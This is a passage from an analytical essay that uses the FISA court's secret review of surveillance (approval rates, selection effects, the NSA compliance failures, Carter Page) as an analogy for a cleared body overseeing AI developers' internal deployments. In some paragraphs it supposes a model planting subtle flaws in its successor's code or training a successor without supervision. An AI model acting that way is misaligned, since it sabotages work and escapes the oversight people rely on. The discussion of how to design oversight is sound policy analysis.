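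She thinks the court's review has real effects, and notes that it could not legitimize anything if it had none. But she claims these gains make political reform harder to win, since defenders of surveillance can point to a judge whenever someone proposes a change.

The lawyer Jennifer Granick was harsher in Just Security's *The Surveillance State's Legalism Isn't About Morals, It's About Manipulating the Rules*, arguing that the agencies bend rules more than they follow them. If she is right, tougher enforcement of the existing rules would help a good deal, whereas on Schlanger's account even perfect compliance would leave the main question unanswered.

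An AI oversight body could easily develop the same problem. Its members would have to decide whether a safety case was complete and whether the company had followed its own testing policy, and those tasks could take up all their time. Nobody would be responsible for asking whether a company should hand its research over to machines at all. Reporters would then hear, correctly, that the deployment had passed review, even though the review had not considered that question.

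### Why a rubber stamp can still reassure

The first and third premises are in tension. If a body approves nearly everything, its approval contains almost no information, and sensible people should ignore it. Suppose 10 of every 100 proposed deployments are harmful, and reviewers approve all 90 harmless ones and nine of the harmful ones. An outsider who knew this would see that 9 of the 99 approved deployments, about 9.1%, are harmful, and would be only a little less worried than before.

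The surveillance record suggests that people in authority don't reason like this. The government had reported the number of FISC orders to Congress every year since 1979, so the court's habit of approving requests was public knowledge when Alito cited its review. A judge deciding a case or a senator explaining a vote mostly needs a reason they can defend in public, and "a court reviewed it" works even if the court nearly always agrees. In the employment cases that Krieger and colleagues studied, judges likewise credited a harassment policy they could see was defective.

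An overseer's reputation for rubber-stamping would therefore weaken the protection its approval gives developers against informed critics. It would weaken that protection much less against officials looking for an excuse not to act, who have most of the power to stop a deployment.

### How developers differ from spy agencies

If the NSA intercepts an American's emails, it invades that person's privacy, and the dispute in *Clapper* was over whether such people could prove it. Internal AI deployment has no comparable target who might sue. If a model planted a flaw in its successor, the harm would come later and could fall on anyone. Someone suing today to prevent it would have great trouble showing a "certainly impending" injury, with or without a cleared body. Such a body would therefore prevent few informed lawsuits, and *Clapper* is better evidence of how officials use a secret reviewer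 than of how one would affect lawsuits over AI.

Criminal trials are also one place where the government must, at least in principle, disclose surveillance. After the Justice Department began notifying defendants, a few people learned that they had been under surveillance and could then challenge the law. Nothing in AI development requires a similar disclosure.

Developers are also private firms. They can't classify their own mistakes, and an employee who talks to a reporter usually risks a lawsuit rather than prison. Customers and investors can put pressure on a company in ways that nobody can on the NSA. Critics therefore have more ways to challenge a developer despite a reassuring approval, so the shield effect might be weaker. On the other hand, freedom-of-information law doesn't apply to private companies, and no statute requires a developer to keep congressional committees informed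 of its plans, as intelligence law requires of the President. A cleared body could also make developers more like the NSA, because once reviewers and company staff share classified findings, an engineer who describes them may be committing a crime.

The public knows too little about internal deployments to object to them, so defenders of a cleared oversight body can fairly argue that there is little challenge for it to suppress.

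### Whether the lost challenge would have changed anything

Challenge did change surveillance once critics had facts. The Justice Department began notifying defendants in late 2013, after its earlier practice had come to light, and Congress later prohibited the bulk collection of phone records. The leak also gave plaintiffs evidence they could cite in court. The American Civil Liberties Union could show that it was a Verizon customer and that a published order covered Verizon's call records. The Congressional Research Service still expected such plaintiffs to struggle, because the government had not singled them out and could withhold the evidence as privileged.

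These events are better evidence that informed challenge works than that the FISC had been holding it back. Before June 2013, secrecy alone would have kept most critics ignorant, whether or not a court was reviewing the programs. The argument about AI also risks confusing the effects of secrecy with those of oversight. Internal deployments are already secret, and people would still know little about them if no cleared body were created. The body can fairly be blamed only for preventing challenge that would have happened without it.

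In the usual version of this argument, a cleared body could forestall a transparency law that legislators haven't passed yet, one that would have given outsiders the facts they now lack. A senator who asks for public reporting on internal models could be told that experts with full access are already handling the matter. Companies might support the body on the understanding that nobody would press for more. The body would also fill the most embarrassing gap in current state law, the lack of any independent way to verify what companies report. That would remove one of the better arguments for opening those reports to researchers.

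The history of surveillance law offers some support for this argument. According to Schlanger, the reformers who passed FISA in 1978 expected agencies to keep Congress informed, and Congress to step in again as new techniques threatened people's privacy. By her account, such interventions have "not played much of a role". The executive order that governs much of American intelligence gained no new substantive protections for civil liberties between 1980 and the time she wrote, although the technology had changed enormously. She blames legislators' lack of expertise and the issue's low profile, and traces both to secrecy.

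A shield effect or ignorance could equally explain the long quiet after 1978. Schlanger describes the FISA system as a useful corrective to the lawlessness that preceded it, and choosing the FISC over the status quo in 1978 would have been right.

Overseers can also inform public debate. Just Security credits the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board with contributing substantially to public understanding and reform of the phone-records and Section 702 programs. But that board publishes reports, so its record is stronger evidence for overseers that publish their findings than for those that keep them confidential.

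The fourth premise is therefore weak if the alternative to a cleared body is current practice, but much stronger if the alternative is a good transparency law that has a real chance of passing. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that chance, and critics who assume such a law would have passed are assuming much of their conclusion.

### Whether the body could make up the loss

The last premise compares two quantities that nobody can observe directly: the harm that reviewers prevent in private and the harm that the public would have prevented had it been less reassured. Critics have some reason for pessimism. Reviewers who depend on the company's account will miss what the company has missed or hidden. Those who see their job as compliance will correct rule violations but leave alone a reckless plan that breaks no rules. In the surveillance case, Schlanger granted that court review had "real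 if limited effects" but still concluded that it was getting in the way of reform.

Defenders of confidential oversight argue that cleared reviewers can see things outsiders never will. Public pressure would not have uncovered the NSA's untrained analysts in 2009, because nobody outside knew that the records existed. A newspaper would be just as unable to see a model inserting subtle flaws into its successor's code. If outsiders now stop almost nothing, a reviewer who catches even a few such problems is an improvement.

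Confidential reviewers are better placed than the public to find a hidden flaw or a safeguard that doesn't work, but less well placed to ask whether a company should be automating its own research at all. If reviewers fixed twenty dangerous flaws in a year while everyone else lost interest in that question, people who think it matters most would count the year as a loss.

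## What near-unanimous approval rates can and cannot show

People who expect a cleared body to approve nearly everything usually cite the record of the FISC. From 1979 to 2012, federal agencies sent the court 33,900 requests and its judges denied 11, an approval rate of 99.97%. Clarke, in *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?* (2014), gives these figures and argues that they are almost no evidence that the court neglected its work. He is largely right, but his reasoning doesn't support citing a high approval rate as evidence of careful review either.

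### How many requests the court denied

Other sources give slightly different totals. *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Court Orders 1979-2022*, a year-by-year table from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, lists no rejections before 2003 and 12 by the end of 2014, nine outright and three partial. Outside the Beltway's *Charting 33 Years’ of FISA Reports to Congress* (2013) also finds 12 denials between 2000 and 2012, but adds a 1997 case that EPIC doesn't count as a rejection. In that case, the court refused an application as written and invited the government to amend it, but the government withdrew it instead.

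Two other borderline cases date from 2002, when the court approved applications with changes that the government treated as partial denials. The government appealed and won, and EPIC leaves these out too. According to Talking Points Memo, the court also partly reversed one of its four refusals from 2003. Clarke's count of 11 probably reflects a different decision about a case like these. The difference matters little, because even 15 denials would be fewer than one in 2,000.

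### Why the count changed after 2015

All these totals come from the Justice Department's yearly reports to Congress, which count only final, signed applications. Walton (2013), a letter from the FISC's presiding judge to the Senate Judiciary Committee, describes the review that comes first. The government must normally send the court a near-final draft at least seven days ahead. A lawyer on the court's staff reads it, often telephones the Justice Department with questions, and writes an analysis of its weaknesses for the judge on duty that week. The staff lawyer then tells the government the judge's preliminary view, and the government can add facts, accept narrower terms, ask for a hearing, file the application unchanged or drop it. Requests dropped at this stage never entered the Justice Department's statistics.

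In October of the same year, Walton (2013) gave the senators an initial figure for July through September, when the court's questions or action led to substantive changes in 24.4% of matters, either to the government's information or to the powers it received. He thought the quarter was typical, but conceded that deciding when a change was "substantial" could be a judgment call. The Justice Department's report for all of 2013 showed that the court modified 34 of 1,588 surveillance applications, about 2%, and denied none.

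The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 requires the director of the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts to publish how many requests the FISC received, granted, modified and denied under each section of the law, according to the office's *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*. The office's counts include drafts that the government abandoned after learning that the court would not approve them. The Justice Department still publishes its older count as well.

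The definitions matter a good deal, and the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts sets them out in its report for 2024:

- An application counts as denied if the court refuses it, if the government withdraws it after a warning, or if the government never files the final version after a warning about the draft.
- It counts as denied in part if the judge approves some targets, places or methods and refuses others.
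- It counts as modified if the proposed order changes in substance. The judge might add a reporting requirement, alter the description of the target, tighten the rules for handling data about Americans, or shorten the surveillance.

The "modified" category excludes changes that the government makes to the application itself, such as adding facts to show probable cause. If a judge sends back a weak application and the government greatly improves it without changing the proposed order, the courts record the request as granted, even though the judge's review made a difference.

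The new counting method made denials appear to jump in 2017. The court denied 26 applications in full and 50 in part, out of 1,614, and The Washington Times (2018) reported a record, compared with only 21 rejections in the court's entire earlier history. That 21 must leave out partial denials, since EPIC's table shows 34 full and partial rejections for 2016 alone. emptywheel's *Contrary to Reports, We Cannot Say FISC Rejected a Record Number* (2018), a post on a blog that follows surveillance law closely, pointed out that the comparison mixed two ways of counting. By the old method, the government filed 1,349 final applications for surveillance or searches in 2017, withdrew two, and had none denied.

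According to emptywheel, the government withdrew or changed three applications in 2017 after the court said it would appoint an outside expert, or amicus. The Administrative Office now reports such cases separately and found none in 2024.

### Four approval rates for one year

The Department of Justice (2026) reports that the courts counted 257 proposed applications in 2025. The judges granted 157 as proposed (61.1%), modified 82 (31.9%), denied 15 in part (5.8%) and denied three in full (1.2%). The department counts 254 final applications, which suggests that the government dropped the three fully denied requests before filing final applications.

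The approval rate for 2025 is therefore 61% if it includes only requests the court approved unchanged, 93% if it also includes those it modified, and 98.8% if it includes everything the court approved at least in part. A defender and a critic of the court could cite correct figures almost 40 points apart. By the department's count, the court approved every final application for electronic surveillance and modified only eight.

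These requests cover electronic surveillance and physical searches, for which the government must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The department reports applications for business records separately. There were three in 2025, and the court modified all of them.

The count also leaves out the much larger Section 702 program. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) estimates that the government had 349,823 targets under Section 702 in 2025, whereas the electronic surveillance orders targeted between 500 and 999 people. The FISC approves the program's rules in documents called certifications, and in 2024 it ruled on three and modified all of them. A certification governing surveillance of hundreds of thousands of people would count as one request in any approval rate, the same as a wiretap on one suspected spy.

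The table shows the trend under the new method for surveillance and searches. The figures up to 2023 come from EPIC, those for 2024 from the Administrative Office, and those for 2025 from the Department of Justice.

| Year | Proposed applications | Granted as proposed | Modified | Denied in part or in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,372 | 69% | 26% | 5% |
| 2020 | 489 | 68% | 25% | 7% |
| 2023 | 363 | 74% | 21% | 4% |
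| 2024 | 308 | 74% | 21% | 5% |
| 2025 | 257 | 61% | 32% | 7% |

The government made 81% fewer requests in 2025 than in 2017, yet the court's refusal rate hardly changed. If the government had stopped making its weaker requests, refusals should have become rarer. ODNI lists many other reasons why such numbers change, including new priorities, new technology and the behaviour of targets.

### Judge Boasberg's defence, and what "modified" hides

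Judge Boasberg, who served on the FISC from 2014 to 2021 and ended as its presiding judge, defended the court at a privacy conference in March 2026. *US judge says FISA court not 'rubber stamp' for US intelligence agencies* (Swift, 2026) reports his estimate that judges require changes to about 20% of applications before approving them. He gave examples of the questions they ask, such as how the government knows that the target, and not his wife, will use a particular computer, and whether a suspicious contact might have been innocent. His estimate fits the 2024 figure but is well below the 2025 figure, which the Justice Department published a month later.

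Critics reply that most of the changes are minor. emptywheel's *The FISA Court Accepted 9% Fewer Combined Applications Last Year* (2018) explains that a modification usually means extra reporting or more careful handling of the data. After Walton released his 24.4% figure, the law professor Stephen Vladeck told CIO that the number was "practically useless" without knowing what kind of pushback it reflected, and that he doubted the pushback was very forceful. In *On the FISA Court and "Rubber Stamping"*, Lin (2015) noted that critics could still call the court a rubber stamp for leaving 76% of applications unchanged, though he thought 76% was "a far cry from 99+ percent".

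Boasberg's examples and his statistic seem to describe partly different things. A judge who asks whose computer it is will often get more facts in reply, and added facts alone do not make an application "modified" in the courts' count. The court may therefore push back more often than the statistic suggests, but the modifications it counts may be milder than his examples. The Administrative Office reports all modifications as one total, so outsiders cannot tell how many were shortened deadlines and how many were rewritten targets.

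Minor changes can also be useful. A new reporting requirement places little immediate burden on the government, but a court that hears only from the government needs reports to learn whether agencies are obeying its orders. Reporting doesn't help much, though, if the surveillance should not have started.

### Why applicants seldom lose

Clarke attributes the high approval rate to a selection effect, a distortion that arises because applicants choose which requests to submit. This explanation assumes that making a request has some downside for the applicant and that applicants can predict which requests will succeed. Both assumptions seem reasonable for the FISC. Applications take lawyers' and intelligence officers' time, and losing in front of the same few judges is embarrassing. The government had made tens of thousands of requests, so it knew the judges' habits.

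When both sides of a lawsuit know who would win, they usually settle, so mostly uncertain cases reach a judge. A government lawyer who wants a wiretap, by contrast, has nobody to settle with and must either ask the court or go without. Asking makes sense only when the court will probably approve.

A lawyer should still be willing to submit a request with an 80% chance of success, and a good many of those would fail. Clarke thinks so few requests fail because the government gets a preview of the judge's view, from which it learns either how to repair a doubtful request or that it should give up. Little uncertainty is left by the time of the final ruling.

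All this is consistent with either a strict court or a lax one, because applicants adapt to whatever standard they meet. An example with 257 requests shows how little we can learn from the denials. Suppose some of the requests are bad, meaning that a fully informed and careful judge would refuse them, and that the reviewer never refuses a good one.

| Reviewer | Bad requests submitted | Bad requests denied | Bad requests approved | Approval rate |
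|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (rejects 90% of bad requests), 2% bad | 5.1 | 4.6 | 0.5 | 98.2% |
| Strict, applicants adapt and submit 0.3% bad | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 99.7% |
| Lax (rejects 5% of bad requests), 2% bad | 5.1 | 0.3 | 4.9 | 99.9% |

Rounded to whole numbers, the strict reviewer denies about five requests at first and about one after the applicants adapt. The lax reviewer denies none in most years and occasionally one. An outsider who saw a single denial could not tell a lax reviewer from a strict one whose applicants submit few bad requests, although the lax reviewer approves more than 60 times as many bad requests. More data would not necessarily help. If only 0.11% of the requests to the strict reviewer were bad, both reviewers would deny one request in a thousand, and their records would look alike no matter how long an outsider watched.

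In the earlier model of net effect, s is the share of harmful deployments that a reviewer stops by any route. If the strict reviewer caused the fall from 2% to 0.3%, its s is above 98%, mostly because people never submitted the harmful requests. The lax reviewer's s is 5%.

The fall in bad requests could be an illusion, however, if applicants had only learned to describe the same bad plans more persuasively.

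An independent team could tell the cases apart by checking a random sample of approved requests against the original evidence. Justice Department auditors have checked some approved FISA applications this way, though their sample was not random. If the team drew 100 approved requests and could recognize every bad one, it would have roughly a 92% chance of finding at least one bad request among the lax reviewer's approvals, and about a 3% chance among those of the strict reviewer with adapted applicants. The sample has to be random because an agency could otherwise choose its best files, and the auditors have to look beyond the application because the judge has already seen it.

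### Other reviewers who rarely refuse

Like the FISC, judges who hear requests for ordinary criminal wiretaps approve nearly all of them. According to Clarke, state and federal agencies made 50,419 such requests between 1968 and 2012, and judges approved 99.93%. Walton makes the same comparison in defence of the FISC, noting that judges turned down only five of 13,593 requests from 2008 to 2012. The Washington Times (2016) reported that they refused none of 4,148 in 2015. In the year to September 2008, judges also approved 760 of 763 requests for search warrants that let the police delay telling the person they searched.

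Clarke uses these figures against other explanations of the FISC's record. James Carr, a former FISC judge, had argued that the government won so often because it had to meet only a low standard of proof. But police who want a delayed search must show both probable cause and a need for delay, and courts almost always approve their requests. One-sided requests also tend to succeed outside policing, though less overwhelmingly. Connecticut judges granted 90% of one-sided requests for restraining orders in domestic abuse cases, and the US patent office granted 92% of requests to re-examine a patent.

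The comparison shows that a near-perfect approval rate is normal when only one side appears, but it can't show that this arrangement works. Clarke accepts that someone could call wiretap judges rubber stamps too. He also notes that wiretaps differ in an important way, since prosecutors usually use the evidence at a trial, where the defendant can attack it, so a lax judge has some chance of being found out.

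Recent figures suggest how large that difference is. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* lists 1,735 criminal wiretaps in 2025, with 5,633 arrests and 503 convictions by year's end. ODNI reports that the government gave notice in only six criminal proceedings in 2025 that it intended to use certain FISA information, up from two the year before. The two systems have similar approval rates, but a defense lawyer is much more likely to challenge a bad criminal wiretap than bad FISA surveillance.

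Britain offers a closer parallel, since its reviewers work in secret but publish how many requests they refuse. Its Judicial Commissioners, who are current or former senior judges, must approve the more intrusive warrants. The *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), from IPCO, the office that supports them, records 13 refusals in about 7,200 decisions, an approval rate of 99.8%. In 93 other cases the commissioners asked the applicant for clarification, and they approved most of these after the applicant supplied more information or revised the request.

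IPCO also breaks the refusals down by type, which is more useful than the total. The commissioners refused eight of 3,036 warrants for hacking into devices, one of 3,059 warrants to intercept communications, and three of only 144 requests to retain confidential lawyer-client material. The refusals are very few, but they suggest that the commissioners were harder to satisfy about lawyer-client material than about routine interception.

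IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* (2025) describes the low number of refusals as a sign of careful applications and rigorous commissioners. That may be so, but a lax office would also refuse few applications and could give the same explanation.

IPCO's better evidence comes from outside the approval process, including its 393 inspections in 2024 of how public authorities used their powers after getting them. The approval rate also does not reflect a dispute that began in 2023, when the Foreign Secretary refused to show the commissioner certain documents. The commissioner challenged the decision and received the documents in September 2024.

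### A 99 percent approval rate for AI

Suppose a cleared body reported that it had approved 99 of the 100 internal deployments it reviewed last year. The figure would be good evidence that the body was not blocking AI development. It would also confirm the critics' premise that the body approves nearly everything, but it would not show that the reviewers had been idle or that the 99 deployments were safe.

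A near-unanimous approval rate would be more suspicious in the body's first year than in its tenth. Clarke's explanation works because the government had decades to learn what the FISC would accept. Nobody yet has that experience with safety cases for AI systems, so developers would probably misjudge the standard fairly often at first, and a strict body would probably refuse or change many early requests. If it approved 99% from the start, the reason could be remarkably cautious developers, a low standard, or private feedback on drafts. To account for that feedback, the body would need to count refusals and changes from the first draft, as the courts now do for the FISC.

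A developer would have little reason to hold back weak requests if a model could write most of the safety case and a denial had no consequences for the developer. It would then be harder to explain a low denial rate as the result of developers submitting only strong requests.

An approval rate leaves out deployments that a developer never submits. emptywheel notes that the government can, and sometimes does, move its wiretapping elsewhere when the FISC rejects a practice. If the rules covered only deployments, a company could similarly avoid review by calling a risky use an experiment or a test, without lowering its approval rate.

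The number of decisions would also be small. Canada's intelligence commissioner reviewed 14 authorizations in 2025, the most in any year so far, approving 13 and partly approving one (Bronskill, 2026). With so few decisions, one refusal changes the approval rate by about seven points, so the percentage is of little use. The commissioner, Simon Noël, instead emphasizes that his decisions create a public record of his concerns and the agencies' responses.

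Developers and reviewers would also have to agree on what counts as one request. Since internal models change continuously, an oversight body might approve each change separately or give standing permission for months of changes. The body could approve 99 small updates and refuse to let a model train its successor without supervision, or it could refuse one of those updates and allow the unsupervised training. The approval rate would be 99% either way.

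Re-examination would work at least as well for AI as for surveillance. If the developer kept a copy of each approved model and logs of what it did, a second team could repeat the tests months later and compare the safety case with the model's actual conduct. With only a few dozen approvals a year, the team could check all of them rather than a sample. It would have to design some of its own tests, because the first reviewers' tests would probably miss the same problems again.

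## What secret surveillance oversight caught and what it missed

The FISC's written opinions, most of them public only since 2013, can show whether judges found anything wrong, which approval rates can't. They often show who noticed a problem, how long that took and what the judge did about it. Donohue counts dealing with the government's errors, omissions and misstatements among the court's main tasks today, a role Congress did not foresee in 1978.

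These opinions are a biased sample. Problems that nobody found produced no opinions, which makes the court look better than it was. The government also still withholds some rulings, a few of which may record successes.

### The alert list

From May 2006 the NSA received daily bulk records of Americans' phone calls, showing who called whom and when, but not what anyone said. The FISC allowed this on the condition that analysts search the records only for phone numbers they reasonably suspected, based on facts they could state, of being linked to a terrorist group.

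In January 2009 the government told the court that the NSA had been breaking this condition since the program began. The agency's computers compared each day's new records with every number on an "alert list" of phone numbers that interested its counterterrorism analysts. According to the FISC's *Order* (2009) of March 2, only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list, about 11%, met the required standard in mid-January.

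In August 2006 the NSA reported a list of 3,980 numbers to the court and wrongly assured the judges that every foreign number on it met the standard. It repeated a similar assurance in every later report up to December 2008. By the agency's account, one of its lawyers had drafted the passage and asked colleagues to check that everything in it was "absolutely true", but nobody corrected it.

Judge Reggie Walton, who later defended the court in his letters to the Senate, ordered the government to say who in the executive branch had known (FISC, 2009). The government admitted in its reply, the Department of Justice's *Memorandum of the United States in Response to the Court's Order* (2009), that the descriptions had been inaccurate. The NSA said that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system. It also argued that some staff had thought the condition covered only archived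 records. Walton wrote that this reading "strains credulity".

By then other breaches had come to light. In April 2008, 31 analysts had unknowingly searched the phone records using 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had checked. The NSA gave its analysts more training and changed the software so that they had to switch on access to the records deliberately. The following winter, two analysts still searched the records with 280 unchecked numbers. In February 2009, the NSA's own review found a second automated tool that had been searching the records improperly since May 2006.

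Walton concluded that the NSA had violated the safeguards so often that they had "never functioned effectively". He let the agency keep collecting records but barred its analysts from searching them unless the court approved the search or someone's life was in imminent danger. The NSA also had to finish reviewing the whole system, and the FBI's director had to submit a sworn statement of the program's value.

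Analysts got their ordinary access back in September 2009. According to a case summary by Homan (2014), compliance problems continued into the next renewal, when Walton dealt with the emails to untrained analysts. A stamp on the March order suggests that the government gave it to Congress's oversight committees three days after Walton signed it. The public first saw it in September 2013, after the leak.

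This case shows secret review at its most useful, since no outsider could have known that the list existed. But the court had accepted false reports for more than two years because it could not test them. Walton admitted that the court "must rely heavily on the government to monitor this program".

### Domestic messages in upstream collection

The NSA gets most of its Section 702 internet material from companies and collects the rest "upstream", by intercepting messages as they cross the network. In its review of the court's opinion, emptywheel (2013) notes that upstream collection supplied 9% of the total, or more than 13.25 million "transactions" in the first half of 2011.

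On May 2, 2011, the government disclosed to the FISC, in what it called a clarification, that the NSA was collecting entire transactions. A transaction is whatever the network transmits as a unit, and it can contain several separate messages. If one message mentioned a target, the NSA received all of them, including those that had nothing to do with the target. The FISC's *Memorandum Opinion* (2011) explains that the judges had approved eight earlier sets of requests believing that the NSA collected only individual messages.

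Judge John Bates spent five months on the problem. He sent the government written questions and follow-up questions, and in July he told senior Justice Department officials that he might be unable to approve the collection. The NSA then drew a representative sample from six months of transactions and reviewed it by hand. Bates held a hearing in September and extended his own deadline three times. The law let the collection continue during his review.

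On October 3 Bates approved most of what the government wanted, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse notes, but refused the part that covered bundled messages. He ruled that the NSA's rules for handling the domestic messages it swept up, tens of thousands a year, violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. He also complained that this was the third time in less than three years, including Walton's case, that the government had disclosed "a substantial misrepresentation" about a major program.

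The government had 30 days to repair the rules. On October 31 the NSA began restricting access to the transactions most likely to contain domestic messages, as the FISC recounted the following year. The FISC accepted the new rules before the end of 2011, and in 2012 the NSA deleted its older upstream data. The opinion became public in August 2013, 22 months after Bates signed it.

Bates did not discover the bundling, and he could hardly have done so from the paperwork he had. But the government had only hinted in its letter that the NSA's protections might not work on transactions, and without his questions, nobody would have had a reason to count the Americans' messages in them.

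### The end of "about" collection

The 2011 fix included a rule against searching upstream data using Americans' names, email addresses or phone numbers. Five years later the government admitted that NSA analysts had been running such searches anyway. According to Lawfare's summary, an inquiry by the NSA's inspector general found the problem "widespread at all periods of review".

The late disclosure troubled the court almost as much as the searches did. Judge Rosemary Collyer was considering the yearly renewal of Section 702 and held a hearing on October 4, 2016 that dealt partly with compliance. The government disclosed the scope of the problem only on October 24, two days before her deadline. She rebuked the government for an institutional "lack of candor".

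According to the FISC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2017), Collyer postponed her decision until the end of January. The government sent an explanation on January 3, but she was not satisfied that it knew how far the problem went. It then asked for an extension until late May, and she granted a shorter one. On March 30 it gave up "about" collection, gathering messages that only mention a target, which had been the main source of domestic messages. Collyer found that this largely resolved the compliance problems and approved the renewal on April 26.

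The public learned of this within weeks. The NSA announced the change two days after the ruling, and the government released the opinion in May 2017.

In *The Problems with Rosemary Collyer’s Shitty Upstream 702 Opinion*, the journalist Marcy Wheeler, who writes emptywheel, says she thinks better of the FISC than most civil libertarians do because she has read its opinions and found it "a source of some control over the executive branch". She says Collyer's ruling undermined that trust. In *The NSA's 12-Year Struggle to Follow the Law*, she objects that the NSA would be able to keep information it had acquired illegally.

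Her complaint is fair but incomplete. Nobody at the NSA seems to have suffered much for five years of forbidden searches, but the delay did lead the agency to collect less. Collyer withheld her approval until the government proposed a solution she could accept, and it chose to end "about" collection, although she had never ordered that.

### Two refusals in 2025

In the 2009, 2011 and 2017 cases, judges were dealing with things the NSA had already done, but in two more recent cases they stopped the government before it acted.

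In January 2025 the FBI asked to use a classified surveillance technique. The law requires probable cause to believe that a foreign power or its agent is using, or is about to use, each "facility" under surveillance, such as a phone line or an email account. The court appointed an outside expert to advise on the legal questions, then refused the request because the FBI had not met this requirement. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence released a redacted version of the opinion in July (ODNI 2025). It does not reveal the technique, so outsiders can follow the legal reasoning but can't judge how much the refusal mattered.

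The other refusal concerned a new certification for international drug trafficking, which Congress had added to the purposes of Section 702 in 2024. The court refused to approve it on February 20, 2025, on what ODNI (2025) calls "narrow grounds". By law, information about Americans counts as foreign intelligence only if it is necessary to a purpose such as national defence, a higher standard than the one for foreigners. The proposed handling rules for the NSA and the CIA did not include that standard. The government rewrote them and the court approved the certification on April 9, according to ODNI (2026). Both opinions became public in August 2025.

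The delay was short, at seven weeks, and the program went ahead. Still, the change was substantive, because the handling rules govern what analysts may do with Americans' messages after the NSA has them. Another ODNI (2025) release shows that the court had also taken outside advice on the government's reading of the drug provision.

The defects in these two cases were legal, and a careful reader could find them by comparing the request with the statute, without any agency having to admit anything.

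### A ruling the public still hasn't seen

On March 17, 2026, the FISC renewed Section 702 surveillance for another year and objected to some of the tools agencies use to search the data. According to The American Prospect (2026), the public knows this only because The New York Times obtained talking points the administration had sent to members of Congress. The court reportedly ordered the agencies to re-engineer the tools to follow the rules on searching for Americans' information.

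Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, told The American Prospect that the tools let the FBI pick people out of lists of those in contact with foreign targets. She thinks an unknown number of such searches are missing from the official count. In a September 2024 opinion that ODNI later summarized, the court had said that the FBI's compliance seemed to be improving and gave some of the credit to a new requirement that the Justice Department audit every search for an American. If the tools were already in use by then and Goitein is right about them, the auditors were checking an incomplete list of searches.

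The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the administration to release the opinion by May 15 so that senators could read it before voting on the law, but the administration did not. Wyden (2026) told his colleagues on June 3 that the opinion described "serious abuses", but he could give the details only in a classified letter that they had to read in a secure room. The administration then missed the legal deadline for declassification in September, as Baratta (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*. EPIC sued for the opinion on November 24, describing the court's order as the only legal document allowing the program to continue.

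Eight days after the ruling, Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, defended Section 702 as the country's "most rigorously overseen" foreign intelligence tool. Himes (2026) added that there had been "zero evidence of intentional abuse" since Congress passed 56 reforms in 2024. He may be right, because a search tool can be badly designed without anyone intending abuse. But the public can't check whether he is, and although the court caught the problem, its finding has not informed the debate over the law for eight months.

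### The program the court kept approving

Walton's 2009 order dealt with how the NSA searched the phone records. In 2006, the court had secretly decided the harder question of whether the agency should have them at all.

The law allowed the FBI to demand business records that were relevant to an authorized terrorism investigation. Nearly all the records in the NSA's database belonged to people who weren't under investigation. The government argued that the whole collection was relevant because analysts could find unknown terrorists only by searching everyone's call records. The judges accepted this argument and kept renewing the program for years.

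Walton wrote in his order that the vast number of irrelevant records would ordinarily be enough to deny the application. The court had approved it because the government swore that the program was vital to national security, and because strict rules would limit who could search the records. By March 2009 he knew that the rules had never worked, but he let the collection continue, mainly because the government still maintained that the program was vital.

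To his credit, Walton also questioned that reason. The NSA had sent the FBI 275 reports, and the government could cite three new preliminary investigations that came from them. Walton said that opening a preliminary investigation "does not seem particularly significant" and told the government that, after nearly three years, it had to justify the program. The government submitted its justification, and the searches resumed.

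Outsiders could not join in because they did not know there was anything to discuss. Even after the leak in June 2013, the FISC approved the next renewal on July 19 and did not write the opinion defending it until August 22, according to FISC's *BR 13-109 Order* (2013), which published a version of the opinion in September. That opinion, FISC's *BR 13-109 Amended Memorandum Opinion and Primary Order* (2013), came seven years after the first approval and was the first full opinion in which the public could read why the court thought the program was lawful.

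The argument went differently once both sides could take part. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, whose members could see the classified evidence, reported in January 2014 that it knew of no case involving a threat to the United States in which the bulk phone records program had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. A three-to-two majority of the board concluded that the law did not authorize the program. In May 2015 the federal appeals court in New York reached the same conclusion in a suit by the American Civil Liberties Union. It held that "relevant" could not cover records of everyone's calls, and that Congress could not have approved a secret interpretation that many of its members had never heard of. Congress ended the bulk collection a few weeks later.

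Judges disagreed about this. A trial judge had upheld the program in the same lawsuit, and FISC judges kept approving it. The appeals court ruled only on the statute and left the constitutional question open. The FISC may have gotten the law right. But even if it did, for seven years it had heard only the government's side of a question about every American's phone records, and it had published nothing that anyone could respond to.

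A later case suggests that having an opposing party in court can make a difference. Agron Hasbajrami, a New York man, pleaded guilty to a terrorism charge before the government told him that it had used evidence from Section 702. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* explains that a court let him withdraw the plea but refused to exclude the evidence. He appealed, and the appeals court held in 2019 that searching the stored data for information about a person in the United States needs its own justification under the Fourth Amendment. In a decision that became public in January 2025, the trial court ruled that the FBI's searches in his case had violated the Constitution (ACLU's *Section 702 Memorandum and Order*), but it still let the evidence stand. The FISC had reviewed the FBI's search rules year after year, and sometimes found them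 deficient, without requiring a warrant.

### Carter Page

The FISC's most embarrassing failure involved the surveillance of one man, Carter Page, who had advised Donald Trump's 2016 campaign and done business in Russia. In October 2016 the FBI asked the court for permission to monitor him as a suspected Russian agent. The court granted the request and three renewals, each approved by a different judge, and the surveillance lasted almost a year.

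In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, reported 17 significant errors and omissions in the four applications, seven in the first and ten more in the renewals. For example, the FBI had not told the court that Page had earlier informed another US agency about his contacts with Russian intelligence officers, or that the main source for a dossier it relied on had contradicted parts of the dossier. An FBI lawyer had altered an email about Page's relationship with the other agency and later pleaded guilty to a crime for doing so. The Justice Department conceded that the last two of the four orders had lacked a valid basis.

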